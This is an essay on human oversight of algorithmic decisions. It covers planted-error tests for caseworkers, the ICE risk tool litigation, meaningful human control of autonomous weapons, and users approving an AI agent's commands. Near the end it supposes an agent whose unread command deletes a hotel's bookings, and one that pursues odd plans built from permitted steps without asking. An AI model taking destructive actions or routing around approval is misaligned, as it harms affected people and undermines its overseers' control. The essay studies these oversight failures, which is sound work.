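The hardship caseworker handles about 13,000 files a year. If 30 of them are tests, they take her four hours at eight minutes each. An official like X would catch about three of the 30, and one like Y about 27. Even with so few files, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If an official catches three out of 30, the usual 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 2% to 27%.

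The department must also look at her overrides in ordinary files, because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. The test files also need clear right answers, which discretionary decisions often lack. Two sensible officials may disagree about whether a family's hardship is serious enough for a payment, so it would be unfair to treat one view as the error. It is safer to plant a factual mistake, such as a summary that omits the ventilator or a refusal that lists someone else's job as the applicant's.

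Writing convincing files takes skill, and officials will learn to recognise clumsy ones. The department should not use live cases unless it can stop every wrong decision before it reaches the applicant. De-Arteaga and her co-authors considered a randomised trial of wrong scores in real child-welfare cases ethically unacceptable. The department should also avoid planting too many errors, since staff who find several a day will stop trusting the tool and behave differently from staff who find one a month.

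Officials who know about the tests will probably check more carefully, as participants in the flight simulations did when researchers made them responsible for accuracy. This benefits applicants, but it means a good result this year is weak evidence of how the same official worked last year.

Legal risk may also make a department hesitate to test its caseworkers with planted errors. If a caseworker catches only three of 30, a claimant's lawyer will want to see the result. It would not prove that she neglected this claimant's file, but it would make her claim that she always reads the evidence very hard to believe. Without a test, the department can keep saying that its staff review every case, and a claimant will struggle to disprove it.

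### Recording a view before seeing the tool's

The department could also ask the caseworker to record her own decision before she sees the tool's recommendation. She worked in this order on the Monday when she read every file first, but she kept no record of her own decisions. If her recorded decision matches the tool's, the recommendation did not cause the agreement. When the two differ, the department can count how often she switches to the tool's answer.

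If an official and a tool are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, the decisions she makes before seeing the tool's answers will differ from them in 180 of 1,000 files. She is right in 90 of these, and the tool is right in the other 90. If she then switches to the tool's answer in 170 of them, her final agreement rate is 99%, and anyone checking the record can see that 17 points of it came from switching. At most 90 of the switches were improvements, so she abandoned at least 80 correct decisions. Her final accuracy is at best 91%, up from 90%.

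A court would find this record much more informative than the 99%. But it would not show that any particular change was thoughtless, because the tool may have pointed out something she had missed. A short note explaining why she changed her mind would help, particularly if it referred to something in the file.

Blind decisions, which an official makes without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, take longer because she has to read the file properly. If she decides three of her sixty daily files this way, and each takes 25 minutes instead of eight, the department loses 51 minutes a day. It could lose less time by sampling fewer files, but it should choose them at random and not tell her in advance which they are. If she needs 25 minutes to reach her own decision, the department will also have to explain how she decides the other 57 files in eight minutes each.

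Blind decisions may become less independent over time. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports experiments in which people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment in every case learned to imitate it, even in the predictions they made before seeing its advice. The researchers warn that people may absorb the algorithm's biases in this way. After a few years with the hardship tool, the caseworker might have learned to refuse the same people it would, even when she doesn't see its recommendation. The department would then need to compare her blind decisions with those of officials who had never used the tool.

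## Workplaces that make disagreement costly, and what courts can order

Tests that plant errors in a tool's recommendations, or have caseworkers decide without seeing them, can show that a caseworker seldom catches the tool's mistakes, but not why. Her employer may be at fault. An official who is willing to depart from a recommendation may face an extra hour's work or an awkward talk with her supervisor if she does. Departments make departures harder mainly by setting quotas, demanding reasons only for departures, requiring approval for them, and leaving options off the screen. The official is still formally free to depart, so a claimant who alleges that her discretion was fettered has to show that these burdens were heavy enough to stop her from departing when she should have.

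### What it costs to disagree

Suppose the hardship caseworker takes 20 minutes longer to override a recommendation than to accept it. If she overrides three of her sixty recommendations, the extra hour cuts the time for ordinary work on each file from eight minutes to seven, which she can probably manage. If ten recommendations are wrong, overriding them all leaves less than five minutes a file, so she must either miss her target or let some errors through. A quota fetters her discretion when managers hold her to it even on days when this many recommendations are wrong.

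A limit on overrides is much worse. If a manager allows a caseworker to depart from 5% of recommendations, she can do so three times a day, and the fourth applicant with a good case loses regardless of what is in the letter. British Oxygen requires an authority to keep listening to applicants, but this caseworker has to stop once she has used her three overrides.

A duty to explain departures from the algorithm's recommendation is usually lawful, but it fetters the official's discretion if the form won't accept a good explanation. For example, the menu might offer "data error" and "new evidence" but no option for exceptional need or other reasons. Requiring explanations only for departures also distorts the evidence, because the caseworker leaves a written explanation on the files she thought hardest about but none on those she may not have read. The department could ask for a sentence whether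 or not she follows the recommendation, but at a minute each that would take an hour a day.

An approval rule deters hardly anyone if supervisors approve nine requests in ten within a few minutes. If they take a day and approve only one in ten, staff will learn not to ask, as Official D did, and the approval figures would be good evidence of de facto fettering.

When software omits an option, there may be no evidence that an official would have chosen it. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of eCAT, a program that American disability examiners must use for initial decisions. It takes them through a series of screens and generates the official explanation that a court later reads. Without amending the regulation, the Social Security Administration once reconfigured eCAT to stop examiners from using a particular medical-vocational rule to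 direct a decision. The agency may have been preventing a common mistake. But if a program blocks reasoning that the law allows, a judge who reads the explanation cannot tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or never had the chance to use it.

### The recommendation that ICE removed

Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain the people they arrest while immigration courts consider deporting them. The statute allows officers to release many of these people, with or without a bond, and ICE accepts that it must decide each case individually.

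ICE's program could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention or a referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in about 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, according to a federal judge's ruling in Manhattan (Hellerstein, 2020, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). Officers could still release people, but detention was now the only outcome the program could recommend.

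Before 6 June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 16% of the people in the data and set a bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and set a bond for only four of 6,901 people. Even among people the program rated low for both danger and flight risk, the share detained without bond rose from 53% to 96%.

According to the detainees' lawyers, the program had also become stricter about who counted as low risk. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* that people who had entered the country unlawfully before 2014 used to receive no risk points for it, and those with an unknown entry date received one point. After the 2017 changes, both groups apparently received 14 points, and ten were enough for a "high risk" rating. If so, people rated low risk after the changes had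 met a stricter standard than the earlier low-risk group but still fared far worse.

ICE replied that it had no policy against release. It pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending charge. Hellerstein answered that this could explain the fall in releases only if the proportion had changed sharply around 2017, which ICE did not claim. ICE also argued that officers were departing from the program's recommendations more often than before. A department might offer this as proof of independent judgment, but Hellerstein thought it did not explain why refusals had soared.

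The missing recommendation was probably not the only cause. Talbert cites an estimate that its removal halved releases, but releases and bonds together fell by more than 90% in New York. According to Belsher and colleagues, ICE had also told its staff in February 2017 to grant release "sparingly". A claimant challenging the practice as a whole doesn't need to separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the software, but she would if she wanted a court to order a change to the software.

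### Two Home Office tools

The Home Office's tool for identifying and prioritising immigration cases, known as IPIC, recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. According to an Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decision on an information request, the Home Office said that staff accept or reject each recommendation and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". If so, staff face no limit on rejections, though they may still have targets for the number of cases they handle.

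Rejecting a recommendation seems to take more work than accepting it. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to training manuals, officials who rejected a recommendation about returning someone to another country had to write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons. To accept one, they only had to click a button and confirm that other records were up to date. The campaign group Privacy International, which has studied the disclosed documents, found that staff have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. According to a statement published by the group, officials had accepted recommendations in some clients' cases without giving any reasons.

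On the present evidence, I don't think this amounts to a fetter. Writing a short explanation is a modest burden, and the published material does not show how often staff reject recommendations. IPIC also recommends what to look at next, so an official who accepts a recommendation may still have a real decision to make about whether to detain or remove the person. The argument would be much stronger if figures showed that almost every recommended action went ahead.

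The visa streaming tool, which the Home Office withdrew in 2020, rated applications red, amber or green. According to an account quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, an officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify this to a more senior officer. The account mentions no similar duty for refusals. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

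Those figures do not prove that the rating made officers prejudge applications, because they still approved nearly half of the red ones and the rest may have been weak. The campaigners who sued argued more persuasively that the tool generated its own evidence. It treated some nationalities as suspect partly because of past refusals, and each new refusal counted against later applicants of the same nationality.

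An approval rule can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries ought to be refused, but only one country's applicants get red ratings. If the extra scrutiny and the need for approval lead officers to refuse 15% of that country's applicants, the next set of data will show a refusal rate 50% higher than the other country's. The red ratings would then appear justified, although the two groups were equally deserving.

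### Students on a spreadsheet

In the spring of 2025, American officials accepted database matches in bulk and terminated thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the government's database for tracking them. Staff had run student visa holders' names through an FBI crime database, which includes people whom prosecutors never charged, and about 6,400 students matched. A student without an active SEVIS record may have to stop studying or working.

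At a hearing in Washington that April, Judge Ana Reyes considered the case of Akshar Patel, a student in Texas. Patel had matched in the database because of a 2018 reckless driving charge, although the same database recorded that prosecutors had dropped it. His name was on a spreadsheet with 733 others, and an official replied within 24 hours of receiving it, "Please terminate all in SEVIS." Reyes inferred from the timing that nobody had checked why each name had come up.

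Even an official who worked through the night would have had less than two minutes for each student. But the wording of the reply is better evidence than the timing. An official who reviewed each case might well have reached the same answer for most of them, but would be very unlikely to have reached it for all 734. The email also covers every student on the list, so no student has to rely on an average, as the hardship applicant might.

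The government had begun restoring students' records a few days before the hearing, after losing a series of early rulings in lawsuits the students had brought. It could reverse the terminations as easily as it had made them, which is one advantage for claimants when officials act in bulk.

Australia began using the Integrated Assessment Tool for home-based aged care in November 2025. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers, and an algorithm converts them into a level of support, which the assessor reportedly cannot override. Because this limit is explicit, a claimant would not need statistics to prove it. Whether it is lawful depends on the legislation. If the law itself ties support to the algorithm's result, the assessor has no discretion to fetter, and people who think the result cruel must take their complaint to Parliament. If the law leaves the level of support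 to an official's judgment, the lack of an override would be a very clear fetter on that discretion.

### Challenging a practice as a whole

An applicant who proves that an official rubber-stamped her case can win a new decision, but the quotas and approval rules will remain in place for the next one. A challenge to the whole practice could remove them, if a court will hear it.

In the ICE case, detainees largely could not challenge their detentions individually, because Congress has barred courts from reviewing an officer's discretionary decision to detain a particular person. An immigration judge could reconsider detention, but only weeks or months later. Hellerstein treated the claim as a challenge to the practice, and held that the challenge did not require a written policy because a court can infer a policy from what an agency does. He cited an earlier case in which an agency had applied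 a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in eight. In March 2020 he barred ICE's New York office from using any release practice "more stringent or more onerous" than those in place before 6 June 2017.

The same lawyers also argued that ICE ignored detainees' disabilities. They had no figures for that, and Hellerstein ordered nothing on it.

A similar injunction would be harder to get now. Congress has restricted class-wide injunctions about these detention provisions, but Judge Hellerstein thought he could grant one because he was only ordering ICE to follow the law. In Garland v Aleman Gonzalez (2022), the Supreme Court held that the restriction generally applies even when officials are misapplying the statute.

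American claimants might instead argue that a change to the software was really a new rule, which an agency normally has to publish for comment before adopting. Talbert would apply this argument only to programs that meet three conditions: officials must use them for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, they limit lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and they feed into the record a court reviews. Small changes to a screen would not count. This approach would let a court judge the change without working out what any officer was thinking.

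English courts are less receptive to statistics. In R (A) v Home Secretary (2021), a convicted sex offender challenged guidance on when the police should tell members of the public about someone's record. The Supreme Court held that a judge should compare a policy's instructions with what the law requires. A policy is unlawful if it sanctions, approves or encourages unlawful conduct, for example by misstating the law in a way that leads officials to break it. It is also unlawful if the authority had a duty to give accurate advice about the law and failed to, or if the policy is presented as a full account of the law but gets it wrong. Lord Sales and Lord Burnett wrote in the judgment that the test does not depend on a statistical analysis of how often people might fail to comply.

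The Court of Appeal had been more generous to claimants two years earlier in BF (Eritrea), a case about children whom immigration officers mistook for adults and detained. Its test, quoted in Administrative Law Matters, was whether a system created "a real risk of a more than minimal number" of unlawful decisions. A claimant could have tried to meet that test with catch rates, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision the same day it decided A.

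Under A, a manual's instruction to consider each recommendation and then accept or reject it is probably lawful, even if staff almost never reject one. A claimant would have a stronger case against an instruction to do something unlawful, such as accepting green files unopened when the statute requires an official to consider them. A claimant might also succeed if a screen is presented as a complete list of the official's options but omits one that the statute allows, since it arguably misstates the law just as a manual with that omission would. I know of no English court that has applied A to a screen.

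Claimants can also challenge an unwritten policy if they can prove it exists. In R (Lumba) v Home Secretary (2011), the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, but for more than two years officials followed a secret, near-blanket rule of detaining them. The Supreme Court held that the secret policy was unlawful. Lumba is a better precedent than A for a claimant who believes staff have an understanding never to depart from the tool, provided she can obtain internal emails that prove it.

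Getting the evidence is often the hardest part. The New York Civil Liberties Union had to sue ICE under freedom-of-information law to get the detention figures, according to its *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. In Britain, ICO's *Home Office* (2024) upheld the Home Office's decision to withhold parts of IPIC's rules under an exemption that protects immigration controls. Schwarzmann wrote in 2024 that the Home Office had no legal duty to assess and disclose an algorithm's risks before using it. The duty of candour should lead to more disclosure once a judicial review is under way, but to get the court's permission to bring one, a claimant must already have an arguable case.

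### What a court can order

A court that finds a decision unlawful will usually quash it and send it back to be made again. It will not normally award the hardship payment itself, because the statute gives that choice to the caseworker. English judges can also suspend a quashing order, which would give a department time to repair its system before hundreds of decisions became invalid at once.

English courts must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the error, unless there are reasons of exceptional public interest to grant one. A department whose software tool is wrong in one case out of fifty could argue that any given applicant had a 98% chance of getting the same answer from someone who read the file. On that argument, if a tool were accurate enough, courts would usually have to refuse applicants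 a remedy for rubber-stamping.

I think a court should reject the argument, because the 98% describes applicants in general, not this one. The tool is much more likely to be wrong about a mother whose letter mentions a ventilator than about most applicants. The department should have to show from her file that a caseworker who read it would still have refused her. Courts elsewhere use tests more favourable to claimants. In Australia, an error usually matters if there is a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different, and Canadian courts may decline to send a case back if the outcome is inevitable.

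Even a successful claimant may receive little money. In Lumba, the Supreme Court held that the detention was false imprisonment but awarded only nominal damages because the Home Office could and would have detained the men under its published policy.

A new decision is worth even less if an official makes it with the same tool. In May 2020, Hellerstein gave ICE until 5 June to make new decisions about the people it had detained, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Belsher and colleagues report that ICE kept using the altered program, and that an official from the New York office testified that officers still considered its recommendation. She said the only change was a new worksheet for recording their reasons. Nobody was assigned to check the completed worksheets.

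ICE had asked Hellerstein to replace his injunction with one that barred it from refusing release without "individualized determinations". He called that wording "useless" because it did not identify the unlawful conduct. His own wording at least set a baseline, so anyone could compare new release figures with those from before June 2017. The detainees' lawyers also asked him to order ICE to set aside the 2017 changes to the program, but the parties later negotiated a settlement.

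The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) left the program as it was, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. ICE agreed to tell its New York officers that the program might never recommend release on its own, that release was "always available", and that the program was "not the final decisionmaker". Officers had to complete a worksheet for everyone the settlement covered, whatever they decided. The detainees' lawyers would receive the worksheets every month and, every quarter, data that included whether the officer and the supervisor had agreed with each recommendation. ICE could still change the program, and had to report only if a listed data field disappeared.

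The instruction seems to have had no effect. Newsday reports that between March 2022 and February 2025 the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for 0.4%. In 2025 Hellerstein found that ICE was violating the settlement and had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, he ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the detainees' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for each day ICE failed to comply.

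The monitoring did produce the figures that proved the breach, which the lawyers previously had to sue to get. But telling officers they are free to disagree does little if their managers do not want them to. If the program was part of the problem, a court would have done better to withhold the program's recommendation from the officers who made the new decisions.

An order like that can be simple. If the mother in the hardship case wins, a different caseworker may open the same summary, which still leaves out the ventilator, and refuse her again. English judges usually let the authority choose how to retake the decision, but it has to follow the court's reasoning. If the judge finds that the summary was the problem and says so, the next caseworker would have to read the letter.

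## Meaningful human control of weapons and AI systems

A court can order a caseworker to read a letter because a statute makes the decision hers. No such statute exists in war or in much of the private use of AI, so people have had to find another basis for deciding what a person must contribute before a machine's action counts as hers. The usual answer is "meaningful human control", the idea that people must be able to direct and answer for what an automated system does.

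### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Its principle was that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) identifies three worries behind the principle. Robots may be unable to tell civilians from fighters or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Some people think it is wrong to let a machine decide whether someone lives, however well the machine works. There may also be nobody it would be fair to blame after a wrongful killing, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

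Many states and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control, partly because it requires more than a "human in the loop". A person in the loop might only push a button by reflex when a light comes on. But nobody had explained what made control meaningful, so engineers could not design for it, and states that endorsed the phrase could still disagree about whether a given weapon met the standard.

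Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both philosophers at Delft, based their account of meaningful human control on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The theory requires that the way a person reaches a decision respond to reasons and be her own. A man with agoraphobia may fail the first requirement, because he can see that someone across the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its crew as one decision-making mechanism, and they derive two conditions that it must meet.

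### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. A system that looks for children near a target must report them if, and only if, they are there. If the commander would call off the attack because of them, the system must also change what it does.

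A record of correct results does not establish this. The philosophers describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new ones without error. It relied on snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A court faces the same question when an official has always agreed with her tool, because it must consider what would have happened in a case where the right answer was different.

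A system that works with probabilities can meet the condition without being perfect, as long as it is reliable enough for its purpose. The reasons can also come from someone other than the operator. For example, a self-driving car should follow the legislature's traffic rules rather than its passenger's private view of them.

Meaningful human control therefore makes someone answerable for what a system does, but the system can still do something terrible. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, then in the philosophers' view she controls the weapon and is to blame for a deliberate unlawful attack.

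### Tracing

To meet the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

The person responsible doesn't have to be the one closest to the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off whether his instruments will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He can't inspect everything himself, so the designers have a duty to make that check possible.

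The same person must understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know exactly what a weapon gets wrong but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained him properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this creates a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant any harm and the programmers and commander together knew everything that mattered.

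Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, think control always requires an operator to decide close to the time of the attack. Mark Roorda has argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control without such a decision. The philosophers agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that following a procedure gives a commander the necessary understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess first, including whether the weapon can comply with the law on that battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

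### The caseworker's signature

One test of tracking is whether the outcome would change if the mother's letter didn't mention that her son depends on a ventilator. If the tool ignores the letter and the caseworker accepts the refusal unread, the outcome would be the same, and the arrangement fails the test. Because the condition applies to the tool and the caseworker together, a careful caseworker with a poor tool could pass, and so could an inattentive caseworker with a very good tool.

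Someone must also decide which reasons the review process should respond to. A caseworker's manager wants sixty files cleared by five o'clock, and the process responds perfectly to that. But the statute requires the caseworker to consider each applicant's circumstances, so the process should be judged by how well it responds to those circumstances.

Nobody in this example meets the tracing condition. The caseworker knows that her name is on the letter and that the mother will blame her, but she does not know that the tool overlooks handwritten pages. The developer knows this but assumes that caseworkers read those pages. The manager who set the quota has never asked. All three still have formal responsibility, because the developer signed a contract, the manager signed the guidance and the caseworker signed the refusal.

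The department could fix the tracing by telling the caseworker what the tool misses. She would then have both kinds of understanding, and it would be fairer to blame her for a refusal she signed without reading. But if she still had no time to open the letter, the mother would still be refused, so training staff without changing the quota would mainly make it easier to find someone to blame.

Philosophical control can also exist without legal authority. An engineer might understand a benefits tool thoroughly, accept responsibility for its results and build it to respond to every relevant fact. The tool could then meet both conditions without a caseworker, but its refusals would still be unlawful under an Act that requires the caseworker to decide.

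The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's institutions, describes a different failure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members could not have corrected the results even if they had understood every flaw.

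### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Much of the debate has been over how to word the requirement for human control. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) reversed the order to "human judgement and control".

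The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript from the closing stages, Turkey's delegate calls the report's requirement "control and human judgment". "Human" in that phrase can be read as describing only the judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, had welcomed the draft's emphasis on the role of humans in the use of force.

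States also disagree about when a person must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates in 2025 whether someone could exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects its target. Turkey stated for the record that the final text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase. At a preparatory meeting that September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Under these positions, a government could count a commander's decision to launch as human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept that only if the commander understood what he was launching.

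The International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted to limit what the weapons could attack. In August, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's practical measures on human judgement and its demand for tests in realistic and variable conditions. But it objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature. Unlike a military radar, which is always a military object, a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may have ordinary passengers by the time the weapon strikes.

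That restriction would make tracking easier, because the weapon would meet fewer situations that it could misjudge. It would also depend much less on trusting the operator than a duty to supervise does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope safely with cyclists. After the report's adoption, Austria's delegate complained that a few states had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

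The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, but it did not commit states to a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts may recommend the instrument's legal form, and that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, thinks a binding one is still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

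About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that any one party can block a decision, and some observers now want to move the negotiations elsewhere. A separate process could produce stricter rules, but the states that most want these weapons might not take part.

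### Targets approved in seconds

Most of the UN talks concern weapons that act without human approval, whereas the dispute over targeting in Gaza has been about people approving targets that a machine proposed. The Israeli military's Lavender system (unrelated to the English planning case) processed large amounts of data to list people as possible targets. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that analysts often approved names with very little scrutiny, sometimes within seconds.

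The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The accounts of the rules and of the reported practice could both be accurate. Britain's Home Office and Canada's immigration department have likewise defended their tools by pointing to what staff are supposed to do. Evidence of what the analysts did would have to come from records of how long they spent on each name, which intelligence they opened and how many names they rejected. The length of the check matters much more if an analyst has never heard of the person than if he has studied him for weeks.

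A check may also be real but far too narrow. An analyst who confirms only that the name on the screen matches the name in the intelligence file will catch a clerical error. But he would approve killing a civilian as readily as a fighter, because he checks none of the facts that decide whether killing the target is lawful.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) disagrees with scholars who have called Lavender a case of automation bias. The paper reserves the term for people who could reasonably have checked the system's output. If the analysts had no time to verify a target, or to act on what they found, it attributes the resulting deaths to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. On that view, much of the blame belongs to whoever decided how quickly the analysts had to work.

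Some philosophers distinguish people who never look at contrary evidence from people who see it and defer to the machine anyway. The second group seems to include some American missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who followed the Patriot system's threat classifications although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. For such people, the philosophers recommend software that adds friction, so that operators have to reflect before accepting a recommendation. An analyst with only a few seconds per target would gain little from such software, because there would be no time to reflect.

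The same distinction applies to the caseworker. She is partly responsible for the failure on files she could have checked in eight minutes, but if nobody could check a file in that time, her department is misusing both her and the tool.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents can request a user's permission before they act. Like a caseworker reviewing an algorithm's recommendation, the user can accept with a click, but usually no statute governs the decision, and the user often has far more requests to review.

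Suppose a hotel's website manager asks an AI agent to repair the booking system, and the agent asks her to approve 80 commands in one afternoon. Judging each command properly would take her about two minutes, or 160 minutes in all, which may be longer than doing the repair herself. She reads the first dozen closely, but by the sixtieth she is approving each command as soon as it appears. She then approves the sixty-first without reading it, and it deletes next month's reservations.

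A user who approves all 80 of an AI agent's commands without understanding them has the same 100% approval rate as a user who understands every command and finds nothing wrong. A user who stops approving individual actions may still be supervising the agent. She might let it work freely on a copy of the system, watch its progress, interrupt when it makes a mistake and inspect the finished changes before they go live. She could well have more control than someone who clicked 80 times. To compare the two, a researcher would need to know how often each interrupted the agent and whether she did so when something was wrong.

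Reviewing an AI agent's work at the end is too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or erasing the only copy of a file, so it makes sense for the agent to request approval only for those. A manager who received four requests in an afternoon would have time to read each one and a reason to do so. Having the agent work on a copy keeps it away from the things it might damage, as a separate lane does for a self-driving car.

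However, the agent may not ask for permission at the right times. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand control to a person in unusual situations. A system can register high uncertainty and carry on unless its designers have built in a way to stop. An agent with a fixed list of commands that need permission might ask about every harmless file, yet carry out a strange plan made up of permitted steps without asking.

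Approval can leave a responsibility gap here too. The manager knows that guests will blame her if they lose their rooms, but she may not realise that the agent can access the live reservations. The agent's developer knows what such programs tend to break and relies on the user to approve each step. If the request had included the warning "this will delete 412 bookings", the manager would have known enough to be held responsible for approving it.

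### What carries over from administrative law

The arithmetic that the Australian judges applied to the minister's evening in Brisbane works for any approver whose computer records the time. Under their approach to summaries, a user could rely on a description of an agent's command if it was accurate and gave the essential content. The description "Update configuration" would not be enough for an update that deletes reservations.

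Everyone who supervises a system needs the authority to refuse its recommendations, but some have less of it than others. The EDPS notes that an operator may hesitate to override a system because she fears the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A military analyst has much to fear from clearing a man who then attacks someone. The website manager loses only a few minutes by refusing, but has difficulty knowing when to refuse. Planting a harmful command in a practice system would therefore reveal more about her supervision than a statement that she was free to say no.

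The duty to decide in person is harder to apply to other cases. The caseworker has it because an Act gives her the choice, while the website manager may delegate her own work to a program, an assistant or a coin toss. The manager's duties to other people come from other sources, such as the hotel's contracts with its guests. A commander's duties come from orders and the laws of war, which may leave open who must approve a target and how closely they must review it.

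Judicial review also needs an affected person who can bring a case. The mother receives a refusal with an official's name on it and can challenge it. A man on a target list normally doesn't know he is on it, and his family may never learn that software proposed him as a target. The hotel's guests will notice that they have lost their rooms and may be able to sue, but their claim would concern that loss, and a judge might never need to ask whether anybody had read the sixty-first command.

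Courts in judicial review can set a decision aside without finding anyone to blame. If the caseworker did not consider the letter, the refusal is unlawful whether she was lazy, exhausted or badly trained, and someone can decide again. An air strike cannot be undone, so the law can only respond afterwards, often by looking for a culprit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A hurried approver may lack several of these, so a court may be unable to convict the person whom the chain of command identifies as responsible. This is why responsibility gaps matter much more in the weapons debate, and why Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

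### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article on the flaws of such policies, he argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these rules expect, and that the rules then legitimise tools that should never have been in use. An agency can buy software too unreliable to decide alone, assign an official to oversee it, and answer every criticism by pointing to her. When something goes wrong, she takes the blame instead of the managers and the supplier.

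Reviewer X's overrides left the department with more wrong decisions than the tool would have made alone, but her presence let the department claim that a trained person had decided every case.

Green would require an agency to first justify using the tool, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. The public should then be able to examine that case. The EDPS makes a less demanding proposal, that organisations should presume a process is automated where staff rely heavily on recommendations, and build their safeguards accordingly. Police in Durham, for example, had the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but they frequently followed it. Under the EDPS's presumption, a department would have to ask whether it could defend the tool's errors if nobody corrected them.

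One objection to Green's proposal is that oversight sometimes works. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, for example, noticed many of the scores that a fault had made too low. But the proposal would still allow such a system, since the county could cite that evidence. The objection is stronger against abandoning oversight altogether than against testing it.

A more serious difficulty is that repealing an oversight rule does not remove the tool. A department might keep the software and dismiss the caseworkers, and the mother would lose the only person who might have read her letter. The rule also gives her a legal argument, because a department that says a person decides must defend what that person did. Green's critique is therefore safest as a reason to add a duty before the tool is used and keep the official's duty afterwards.

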